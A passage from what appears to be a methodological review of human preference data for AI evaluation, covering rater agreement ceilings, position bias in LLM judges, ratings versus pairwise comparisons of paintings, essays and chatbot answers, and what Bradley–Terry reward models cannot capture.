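| Vote | Share of pairs | Published formula | Match with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% |
| Average | | 74.1% | 60.2% |

Only the 3–2 row changes. When their own vote is left out, each of the three designers on the winning side faces a 2–2 tie, which counts as half a match. Each of the two on the losing side faces a 3–1 majority for the other image, which counts as no match. That makes 1.5 matches out of five, or 30%. With this method, coin-tossers score 50%, as they should.

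Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare one person's brain activity with a group average. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* treats the result as a slight overestimate if the average includes that person, and as a lower bound if it doesn't. With only five voters, including a voter in the group they are compared with produces more than a slight overestimate.

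The trained model reached 61.1%, which Zhu and Hirsch describe as 13 points below the human benchmark. The 61.1% measures agreement with the majority of all five designers, so it isn't directly comparable with a single designer's 60.2% either. The model scored 65.3% on unanimous pairs, 60.0% on 4–1 pairs and 60.2% on 3–2 pairs. If we remove one designer at random and count ties as half, its overall score falls to about 58.2%, two points below a single designer's.

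*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a formal version of this comparison. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and researchers can let the model score slightly lower because it costs less than a person. Each answer is scored by the share of the remaining annotators who gave it, not only by whether it matches the majority. On that measure, a TASTE designer scores 57.6% and the model about 55.8%, again a gap of about two points.

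The model's 61.1% accuracy may be too high. It is the best score among several versions on validation data, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate performance. Simpler versions reached about 58%. Zhu and Hirsch don't describe how they separated validation pairs from training pairs or say how many validation pairs they used. If they held out a tenth of the 4,320 pairs, the margin of error would be almost five points.

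Compared with the best simple version, the winning version's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.2% on 3–2 pairs but fell from 67.7% to 65.3% on unanimous ones. One changed vote would reverse the label on a 3–2 pair, so a model that had better learned designers' shared taste should improve mainly on the other pairs. Some of the gain may therefore be luck. A model could also do fairly well just by recognising each generator's style, so it would be useful to compare it with a rule that always picks the image from whichever generator wins most often.

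A model could do better than match one designer. For research reports, three votes per pair left the ceiling anywhere between 71% and 92%, and TASTE's five votes narrow the range. Suppose each pair has a fixed share of designers who would prefer its favourite, and the five votes are independent. The reported splits could arise if about 4% of pairs had a unanimous favourite and the rest divided designers 67 to 33, or if just over half the pairs divided designers evenly and the rest divided them 79 to 21. A model that always picked the favourite would match the panel's majority 81% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. The trained model performs close to the level of one designer, but at least nine points below a perfect model of designers' shared taste.

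### Judges that follow the order

Existing systems did worse. Zhu and Hirsch tested three image-scoring models and six LLM judges that accept images as input. These systems agreed with the five-designer majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time. The best was HPSv2.1, a scorer trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of AI images. The worst was a version of the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which scores the image without using the brief. It agreed with the designers 41.1% of the time on whether the requested wording had appeared, so it tended to favour the image that they thought had worse text.

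The six LLM judges performed poorly partly because of position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears. Zhu and Hirsch showed each judge every pair in both orders. If a judge picked the first image both times, it had chosen a different image each time, a reversal they counted as half correct. The share of pairs with reversals ranged from 44% for Gemma-3-27B to 87% for Kimi-VL-A3B. Reversals were generally more common for abstract questions than for overall preference. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, reversed on 90% of pairs for colour harmony and 53% for overall preference in the style panel.

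On the remaining pairs, the judges agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time, and those that reversed most often scored highest. Zhu and Hirsch interpret this as a trade-off in which the more biased judges perceive design better when they do commit to an answer. But the pattern follows almost automatically from the scoring. If *b* is the share of reversed pairs and *c* is accuracy on the rest, then

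$$\text{overall accuracy} = 0.5\,b + c\,(1-b)$$

All six judges had an overall accuracy near 53%. A judge that reverses its choice on 44% of pairs needs to be right on 55% of the rest to reach 53%, while one that reverses on 77.5% needs 63%. But the more biased judges may have been consistent only on the easiest pairs, which would raise their accuracy there. Comparing all six on the same pairs would show whether any of them judges design better.

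A judge without position bias can still reverse its choices. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) considers a judge that ignores order and picks its preferred item with probability *p* each time. Such a judge reverses on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, which is never more than 50%. Kimi's reversal rate of 87% is far above that limit, but the rates for Gemma-3 (44%) and Qwen3-VL-32B (46%) are below it, so for those two models the reversal rate alone can't separate position bias from other instability.

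Position bias is common outside graphic design as well:

- **Summaries.** In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges reversed on between 24% and 53% of forced choices.
- **Long-form writing.** *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports reversals on 78.7% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset and 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on another.
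- **Edited videos.** In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), human edits beat AI edits 55.6% of the time when the judge saw them first and 20.2% when it saw them second.

Repeating a question with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. The video judge gave the same verdict in 83% to 87% of repeated trials. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on chatbot answers and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly repeatable but strongly biased. Qwen chose the first answer about 69% of the time. Some other judges showed almost no overall preference for either position. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 0.4 points from an even split. Newer models generally did better, though GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points from an even split.

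TASTE's judges were open models with at most 33 billion active parameters, so their scores don't show what stronger models can do. In *AUV-Bench*, newer frontier models agreed moderately with professional designers when scoring one web page at a time, a task with no order to follow. They were much worse at finding specific flaws. The best model identified the damaged version of a page, the type of problem and its exact location in 24.7% of cases.

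Training on expert judgments may also reduce position bias. *AesRM* (2026), a reward model trained on expert feedback about videos, reversed its preference on fewer than 20% of pairs when the order was swapped.

### Pooled labels and personal models

Zhu and Hirsch recommend training one model on everyone's labels, with more weight on pairs where designers agreed. They advise against separate models for different tastes because they found no factions with the cycle test. But factions can exist without producing cycles, so the test result doesn't support that advice. They also didn't train a personal model to compare with the pooled one.

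Hopkins and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that disagreement between professionals often reflects real differences in taste, so models should meet shared standards reliably but let users steer the style. The professionals in their study agreed more about prompt following than about visual appeal. One described an advertising image as "editorial and stylish", while another thought the same image looked cheap.

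Such comments make differences in taste plausible, but the study had no repeated judgments to separate them from noise. Agreement also changed with the stage of work. For landing pages, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings, fell from 0.484 for first ideas to 0.293 for mockups. If five people ranked at random, W would average 0.2. The outputs may have become harder to tell apart, leaving more room for taste and chance to affect the rankings.

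Pooling makes sense when a developer knows nothing about the user, because the designers' shared taste is then the only basis for a prediction. It becomes less attractive once the user has made some choices, because much of people's disagreement is stable, as repeated ratings of paintings showed. However, *DesignPref*'s personal models gained less than three points over its pooled one. Giving extra weight to unanimous pairs helps a model learn the shared taste but reduces the influence of the pairs that distinguish one designer from another.

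TASTE would allow a better test than the one Zhu and Hirsch ran. Each of its designers ranked images for 320 or 400 briefs, the equivalent of 1,920 or 2,400 comparisons, while *DesignPref*'s personal models were trained on 360 comparisons. Researchers could train a pooled model, add a small adjustment for each designer, and test both versions on new briefs. If the adjustment improved predictions for the outlier in the style panel, that designer would have a consistent taste that the pooled model had treated as noise.

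## The same paintings scored and compared by the same experts

Most of the studies so far collected either ratings or comparisons, so they can't show which method makes people agree more. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected both from the same experts for the same paintings. Their dataset, PPaint, has 150 Chinese paintings: 50 of flowers and birds, 50 of landscapes and 50 of figures. Each group of paintings had its own panel of five specialists from fine-arts academies, 15 people in all. The specialists judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception (roughly, a painting's mood) and overall quality.

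Each expert first gave every painting in the group a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on each quality. After a two-day break, the same expert saw the paintings in pairs and, for each quality, chose one or declared a tie. The experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each group. In total, they gave 3,750 ratings and made 45,900 comparisons.

### Four measures of agreement

The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. These are averages over the groups and qualities, except for the third row, which covers only overall quality:

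| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Good, medium and poor paintings in the right order | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Pairs that one expert orders as the panel does | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings separately for each expert, once from the ratings and once from the comparisons. Kendall's W measures how closely such rankings agree. For five experts, it averages 0.2 if the rankings are random and equals 1 if they are identical. The average correlation between two experts' rankings is (5W − 1)/4, which gives about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

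For the second measure, the researchers repeatedly split the panel in two and correlated the halves' rankings. This measure adds little to W, because correlations of 0.74 and 0.62 between individuals would alone produce the gap of about 0.08 that the researchers found between the two methods.

The third measure draws on a discussion in which experts sorted the paintings into three levels of quality. The researchers took one painting from each level and checked whether the ranking put all three in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in six. Of the four measures, only this one tests the rankings against something other than the ratings and comparisons, though the levels are expert opinion too. The fourth measure is probably too high for both methods because it counts each expert's own judgments as part of the panel's, as TASTE's single-rater ceiling does.

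### Strict experts and coarse scores

Zhao and colleagues argue that comparison helps because experts differ in how they use a rating scale. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although each expert had studied reference paintings for the five levels and could look at them again while rating. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another did so in 81%.

Strictness alone can't explain the gap in Kendall's W, which compares rankings. If one expert gives three paintings 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the two rankings are identical. Strictness does affect measures that compare the scores directly, such as Krippendorff's alpha. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people who rated the output of eight AI systems gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. For one pair of these raters, the scores had a weak positive correlation of 0.166, but alpha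 was −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

Coarse scores affect rankings because they create ties. An expert who spreads 50 paintings evenly over five scores leaves 18% of the pairs tied. One who gives a 1 or a 5 in 81% of ratings leaves at least about a third of them tied. How far comparisons outperform ratings therefore depends on how a measure handles ties. Spearman's correlation, which compares positions in two rankings, averaged 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. Kendall's tau averaged 0.552 for comparisons and 0.532 for ratings, a much smaller gap. The usual version of tau corrects for ties in a way that favours coarse scales, so the real gap probably lies between the two. A ten-point scale might have narrowed it.

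The experts also differed in how often they declared a tie. Some never did, and one did so 25.7% of the time. Every expert chose the first painting in more than half of the comparisons, with rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. If placement were random and position had no effect, the first painting should win about half the time at most, so either the better painting tended to come first or the experts favoured that position. If all five saw each pair in the same order, a shared position bias would make them appear to agree more about the paintings than they did.

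### Half an hour of rating, seven hours of comparing

For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with Elo, a method invented for chess players. Every painting starts with the same score, *q*, which changes after each comparison:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q_{\text{old}} + K(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

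The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is calculated from the difference between the two paintings' scores, using the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry model. With K = 32, a win over an equally scored painting adds 16 points to the winner and takes 16 from the loser. The program goes through all the comparisons 150 times. A careless choice barely changes the score of a painting that has two dozen comparisons, whereas a single careless rating decides the painting's place in that expert's ranking. Comparison's advantage could therefore come partly from averaging many judgments by the same person.

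Zhao and colleagues ran two control experiments and concluded that the advantage is "intrinsic to the protocol". In the first, they left out Elo and turned each expert's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. An expert who had given painting A a 4 and painting B a 3 counted as choosing A, and equal ratings counted as a tie. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the real choices and 0.306 for the derived ones. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs with real choices and 28.7% with derived ones.

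Some of the advantage therefore remains without a fitted ranking. But the five-point scale still produces extra ties, which lower agreement on the choices derived from the ratings. The experts also knew the paintings better when they compared them, because they had already rated every painting and then saw each one in about 24 pairs.

The second control gave both methods the same number of experts. A single expert's ranking correlated with the full panel's at 0.860 for comparisons and 0.791 for ratings. With three experts, the correlations were 0.947 and 0.910. Comparing still took much longer than rating. The 15 experts spent about 108 hours in total comparing and 7 hours rating, or roughly seven hours and half an hour each.

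By a rough estimate from the Spearman–Brown formula, the average ratings of nine similar experts would be about as reliable as the comparisons of five. Nine experts could rate one group of paintings in a little over four hours of combined work, while the five experts' comparisons took about 36. The researchers may also have collected more comparisons than they needed. When they tried different numbers of pairs, using an AI model's choices in place of the experts', the ranking stopped improving much well before 612 pairs. Comparison makes more sense if only five suitable experts exist and they can easily spare the time.

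### Anchoring the ranking to the ratings

A ranking, like a reward model's scores, doesn't show whether even the top painting is good. It also can't show whether a landscape is better than a flower painting if nobody compared the two. Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to put the paintings on a common scale.

For each group and quality, they chose anchors from the paintings that the experts had rated at about 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement, taking up to two at each level. Each anchor has a target Elo score, with 400 points between neighbouring levels. After every pass through the comparisons, the program moves each anchor 15% of the way back to its target. The comparisons determine where the other paintings fall relative to the anchors.

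A final formula converts an Elo score *q* into a score between 1 and 5:

$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

The researchers chose *a* and *b* to fit the anchors from all groups and qualities together. A painting gets a 3 if *aq* + *b* is 0, and a 4 if it is 1.1. There are no anchors at 1 or 5, so scores near the ends of the scale depend heavily on the shape of this curve.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues recalculated the scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, using the same anchors. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without. The paper calls these differences errors, but the true scores are unknown. Anchoring hardly affected the order of the paintings, since the two methods' rankings correlated at 0.995 with anchors and 0.999 without.

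The smaller difference isn't strong evidence that the anchored scores are right. Both methods pull the same paintings towards the same levels, so their results should move closer together even if those levels are wrong. The researchers also chose the 400-point spacing after comparing the methods' agreement under seven settings.

No expert rated both a landscape and a flower painting, so a 4 on the common scale means the same in both groups only if the two panels were equally strict. The reference paintings may have helped align the panels, but they also differed between groups.

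Even an imperfect scale can reveal problems that a ranking hides. Qwen3-VL-8B, an AI model that accepts images, gave the paintings an average score of 4.48, while their anchored scores averaged 2.95. Its ranking still correlated moderately with the experts' (about 0.5), so a test based only on order would have missed how much too high its scores were.

### Chatbot answers

Comparing answers in pairs had no clear advantage over rating them one at a time in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). In the study, 33 computer-science students judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two students judging each pair. Each student rated answers individually from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same answers in pairs. Agreement between students, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43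 for the comparisons, which recorded both the preferred answer and how much better it was. For the preferred answer alone, kappa was 0.38 when derived from the ratings and 0.40 when students chose directly.

The students disagreed about mostly different pairs under the two methods. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and comparisons measure somewhat different things. But noise could produce a similar pattern, because only two people judged each pair and one odd answer was enough to make it look contested.

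In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that ratings and direct choices disagreed on about 59% of 500 pairs of chatbot answers. In 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in only 14.2% did the two methods pick opposite winners. The researchers also measured how often one person's choices matched the majority of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half a match, and got 62.7%. Scored the same way, ratings and choices match 63.1% of the time, so changing the method made about as much difference as changing the person.

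Two NVIDIA datasets suggest that comparison has at most a small advantage. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of chatbot answers, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons of the same answers. Before filtering, agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.465 for ratings of helpfulness and 0.489 for comparisons. After the researchers removed outlying judgments and contested items, the figures rose to 0.791 and 0.878, so filtering affected agreement far more than the choice of method did.

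Comparisons did pick up differences that the ratings missed, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. This extra information made little difference to the reward models. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models recognise better answers, the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons raised the score to 93.7.

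### School essays with the clock running

Research on exam marking comes closer to separating the effect of comparing from the effect of the number of judgments. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 English essays that 17 examiners had marked in the ordinary way and a separate group of examiners had compared in pairs. Benton and Gallacher replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, won by whichever essay a marker had given the higher mark. The artificial comparisons predicted the students' results in other English assessments about as well as the real ones.

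Comparison did better than a single ordinary mark, but almost half of that advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how strict each examiner was and how widely they spread their marks. Strictness matters more here than in PPaint because each essay gets only one mark, so its result depends on which examiner reads it.

A newer study also measured the time. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, asked experienced examiners to judge English essays either by comparing pairs or by giving two quick scores, one for content and organisation and one for technical accuracy. The last column shows how well the results correlated with the students' marks on a similar essay:

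| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick scores | 2 | 104 | 0.68 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Quick scores | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 6 | 183 | 0.66 |
| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |

Three quick scores did as well as ten comparisons in about half the time. The study doesn't prove that quick scores are better, because the differences in correlation between the methods weren't statistically significant and each method used a different set of essays. Still, its results make PPaint's higher agreement a weak reason to choose comparison when researchers can rate more items or use more raters.

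Raters can also combine scoring and comparison by scoring two items side by side. In *SAM Audio* (2025), a study of AI-processed sound, this narrowed the margin of error for the difference between two models by up to about 20% compared with scoring each clip alone. However, clips got lower scores when the other clip was better, so a 4 in one pair may not mean the same as a 4 in another.

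## What pairwise choices cannot determine

Comparing two items can take longer than rating them, and it leaves out information that more votes can't supply. Different states of opinion can produce exactly the same votes, and no formula can then tell them apart, because the question asked doesn't distinguish them. Pairwise votes therefore don't show how good the items are in absolute terms, how strongly people feel, whether the raters belong to opposing camps, or whether a model's outputs are too alike. Cycles do show up in the votes, but the Bradley–Terry model can't represent them.

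### Two good stories or two bad ones

Only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so two bad stories can get the same scores as two good ones. Fang and colleagues describe the usual ways to settle on one set of scores, which are to make them add up to zero or to set one item's score to zero. Both are conventions that don't measure quality.

Raters normally compare outputs for the same prompt, so their choices also cannot determine how a reward model's scores should compare across prompts. A developer could add 5 to the score of every story about two sisters and subtract 3 from the score of every limerick about tax without changing the reward model's predictions for any pair that people judged. This does no harm when the generator chooses among outputs for one prompt, since their scores all shift by the same amount. It matters if the developer keeps every output that scores above 2,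 or uses the scores to find the prompts on which the generator writes badly.

One remedy is to compare new work with a reference item whose quality people already know. For example, editors could pick a story they would only just publish, and raters could compare new stories with it. A story that usually wins is probably publishable. Each kind of writing needs its own reference item, or some comparisons that link it to the other kinds. Developers can also anchor the scores from comparisons to ratings, as Zhao and colleagues did for Chinese paintings. The easiest option may be to ask raters one more question after each choice, such as whether the winner is good enough to publish.

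### A slight preference and a passionate one

Suppose 90 of 100 readers like story A slightly more than story B, and 60 of 100 like story C far more than story D. The Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it is log(90/10) = 2.20 for the first pair and log(60/40) = 0.41 for the second. The first gap is larger, even though the readers who chose A preferred it only slightly, because the gap depends on how many readers choose each story and not on how strongly they prefer it.

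Suppose 90% of readers prefer A to B by one point on a ten-point scale, 60% prefer C to D by eight points, and the minority in each pair has a one-point preference for the other option. A's average advantage over B is then 0.8 points (0.9 − 0.1), and C's over D is 4.4 points (4.8 − 0.4). A developer who wants to please readers as much as possible on average should care more about the second pair, but a reward model trained on pairwise choices gives that pair the smaller score gap.

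The order can also come out wrong. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of readers and summaries of three lengths:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary comes first in the fitted ranking despite having the lowest average value. If each reader's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it beats each rival only 50.3% of the time. If readers always choose the summary they value more, it wins two thirds of the votes against each rival. In both cases, a mild preference in one group counts as much, or nearly as much, as a strong preference in another.

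Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the average value from anonymous choices, however many there are. They find that a second choice from the same person helps, because a developer can then estimate how much people differ and partly correct for it. But the method assumes that people choose less consistently when their preference is weaker, so someone who always chooses the slightly warmer shade of grey would appear to have a strong preference even if they had a weak one.

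Researchers can instead ask raters how strongly they prefer their choice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* mentions two ways to use the answers in the Bradley–Terry loss, both of which NVIDIA's researchers studied for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. One gives strong votes more weight. If each of C's 60 supporters counts three times and each of D's 40 counts once, the gap rises from 0.41 to log(180/40) = 1.50. But if D's supporters also feel strongly, the weights cancel and the gap stays at 0.41.

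The other method, like the one Meta used for Llama 2, requires a wider gap after a strong vote. Its result does change when both sides feel strongly. With a required margin of 3, the gap between C and D becomes about 2.3. Both methods still work only if everyone means the same thing by "much better", which was far from true of the designers who compared app screens.

### Cycles and the scores fitted to them

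A group of consistent people can produce a majority cycle, but one person can produce a cycle too. Raheja and Pochhi explain that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose a designer goes by legibility when two posters differ clearly in it, by at least two points, and otherwise picks the more beautiful one:

| Poster | Legibility | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
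| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

A designer chooses the more beautiful of two options unless it is much harder to read. The designer prefers B to A and C to B for their beauty, but prefers A to C because C is much harder to read than A. The rule is sensible, but it produces circular preferences.

A computer will fit Bradley–Terry scores to such choices anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what the scores then mean. With unlimited data, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the real choice probabilities, and each pair counts in proportion to how often people compared it. If $p_{ij}$ is the real probability that *i* beats *j*, $w_{ij}$ is the pair's share of the comparisons and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve, training minimises

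$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the prediction is from the truth.

Suppose poster A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the posters equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If they instead compare A with B and B with C 100 times each, but A with C only 10 times, the best scores are roughly 2, 1 and 0. The model then predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, although A actually wins 20%. Collecting ten times as many votes in the same proportions would produce the same scores. If A and B were the rarely compared pair instead, the model would rank B first and A last.

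The formula can also fail without a cycle. It holds exactly only if odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 4 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, A must beat C at 16 to 1. Shirali and colleagues show that a mixture of people with different tastes generally breaks this rule, even if each person follows it. When that happens, the fitted scores rank items by Borda count, which is how often an item beats a randomly chosen rival, so the ranking depends on which rivals are in the dataset.

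In one example with three responses, the second has the highest average value, but raising the third's share of the data from 2% to 4% moves the first to the top of the ranking. The first two were almost tied, at 49.8% to 50.2%, so most real rankings won't be this fragile.

Pukdee and colleagues also find that the formula always holds when a developer draws every winner from one source and, independently, every loser from another. The score then measures how much more likely a text is to come from the winners' source than from the losers'. The model fits perfectly, but if one source is a strong generator and the other a weak one, it may have learned only to recognise which generator wrote the text.

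General preference models avoid the problem by estimating the probability for each pair without requiring a score for each item. This takes many more numbers. For 50 paintings, Bradley–Terry needs 49 and a completely free model needs 1,225, one for every pair. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, reduce the burden by assuming that a few hidden patterns explain most of the results. In a simple version, each poster has a position on a circle, and the log-odds that *i* beats *j* are

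$$m_{ij} = 1.6\,\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

With A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, this reproduces the 80% cycle exactly.

Lee and Chen tested their method on tennis and on the computer game StarCraft II, where players' strategies can counter one another. For StarCraft, they estimate that more than 70% of triplets of players break the ordering rule that Bradley–Terry imposes. That figure covers not only cycles but also triplets in which one player does better against the stronger of two opponents than against the weaker. Evidence from taste is much less striking, since TASTE's designers produced fewer majority cycles than chance would.

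If there is a cycle, a developer also has to decide what the generator should produce. Raheja and Pochhi describe Nash learning, which looks for a mix of outputs that people prefer at least half the time to any other mix. For the 80% cycle, the generator would produce each poster a third of the time. But this method doesn't protect minority tastes. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, and there is no penalty for drifting from the original model, the generator would produce only A.

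### Half the raters against the other half

Suppose half the raters rank three stories A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone flipped a coin. Two small changes to the question separate these cases:

| Question | Two opposed camps | Coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two stories is better? | 50–50 on every pair | 50–50 on every pair |
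| Which of the three is best? | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% | A third each |
| The same person compares B with A, then B with C | B wins exactly once for every rater | B wins exactly once for half the raters |

The last question works only if the dataset records who gave each answer. An anonymous list of pairs does not show which answers came from the same person.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, treat the problem more generally. They describe each story by its features and each person by weights on those features, so one person might value humour and another suspense. If half the people have weights β and half have −β, they split evenly on every pair of stories, whatever β is. One two-way choice per person therefore wouldn't reveal their tastes, even with infinitely many people.

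A single choice from three options can reveal them. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from a 2012 paper in econometrics by Fox and others, which proves that only one distribution of tastes fits the choices if these conditions hold:

- Each person's value for an item is a weighted sum of known features, and their choices follow the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, squares and higher powers to determine it.
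- The items vary enough in every feature, including by small amounts.
- People's tastes are unrelated to the items they see.

The last condition fails when users judge answers to their own requests, because horror fans tend to ask for horror. The first condition is a strong assumption for fiction, where nobody has a complete list of the features that matter. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it can't be used to work out how many people a real study needs.

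Chidambaram and colleagues compared three-way with two-way choices using simulated people who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice. An algorithm sorted the choices into groups and trained a separate model for each group. For each of the opposite personalities, the best model was 58.4% accurate with three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse (63.4% against 65.1%). Models trained with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%, so one three-way choice per person closed only part of the gap.

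Perfectly opposed camps are one case of a more general problem. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people's values for the items follow a bell-shaped distribution, in which people who like one item may also tend to like another. It proves that for any such distribution over three or more items, infinitely many others give the same results for every pair. Asking people to pick the best of three items is enough to identify the right distribution.

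They also give a number of rankings that guarantees an accurate estimate. This number grows with the square of the number of items, which they show is close to the best possible. It also grows with 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the share of the rarest order among any three items. If the rarest order occurs 10% of the time, that factor is 10²⁴. Far fewer rankings may be needed, but the guaranteed number is too large to use in planning a study.

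The other remedy is to collect many two-way choices from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works if the pairs are varied enough, but the number of choices must grow with the number of features. A modern reward model has thousands of internal features, and nobody would answer that many questions. A developer could instead measure only a few broad differences between people, such as whether they like plain or ornate prose, which would take far fewer answers.

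An even split can also mean that most raters saw no difference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting disagreement, passing whims and hidden ties. As with the repeated ratings of paintings, asking the same person again reveals the lasting part, which they call τ:

$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

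Each *D* is the chance that two answers disagree. In *DesignPref*, designers disagreed with one another on 37.6% of pairs. If designers judging the same pairs twice had changed 25% of their own answers, lasting differences between designers would account for the other 12.6 points. The formula assumes that people don't remember their first answer, so the second judgment should come days later.

Repeated comparisons of the same pair can't distinguish a rater whose preference changes on a whim from one who has no preference, because a rater who sees no difference may also answer at random each time. To distinguish them, raters need a "no preference" button. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data, and real raters differ in how often they use such a button, just as the experts who compared Chinese paintings differed in how often they declared ties.

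### Ten winners with one plot

Pairwise choices between single stories cannot show whether a model repeats itself. Suppose a model writes ten stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter from his dead wife, and raters prefer each one to a story by an older model. Each rater sees only one of the ten, so none of them has a reason to object to the repetition. A reader who gets all ten will be bored, but the dataset contains no judgments of the ten stories together.

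Pairwise votes can also fail to show the value of variety when each reader wants only one story. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recall a 1960 puzzle by the economist Gérard Debreu about red and blue buses, which can be adapted to stories. Suppose half of readers want a comedy and half want a ghost story, and they can choose from one comedy and two nearly identical ghost stories. Every pair splits evenly, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three stories the same score and predicts that each will be the favourite of a third of readers. But half choose the comedy and a quarter choose each ghost story. A site with room for two stories should offer the comedy and one ghost story, but the pairwise votes don't show that this is better than offering both ghost stories.

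Preference data may also push models more directly towards similar outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measured a text's familiarity by how probable it was under a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, with no preference training.

The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer, meaning the one more probable under a base model, tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, depending on the base model, when it went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more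 typical.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. A clear, well-organised answer is probably both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, so some of the effect may be a sound judgment about clarity. The pairs also came from ratings of chatbot answers, not from choices between stories. In a second test, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models agreed with the preferred answer in four other datasets 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but the published rates start at 51.6%, which is within the margin of error of 50%. GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of the datasets.

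The paper then adds typicality to the reward, with a weight α. If β is the penalty for drifting from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and several outputs are equally good, the trained model produces each with probability

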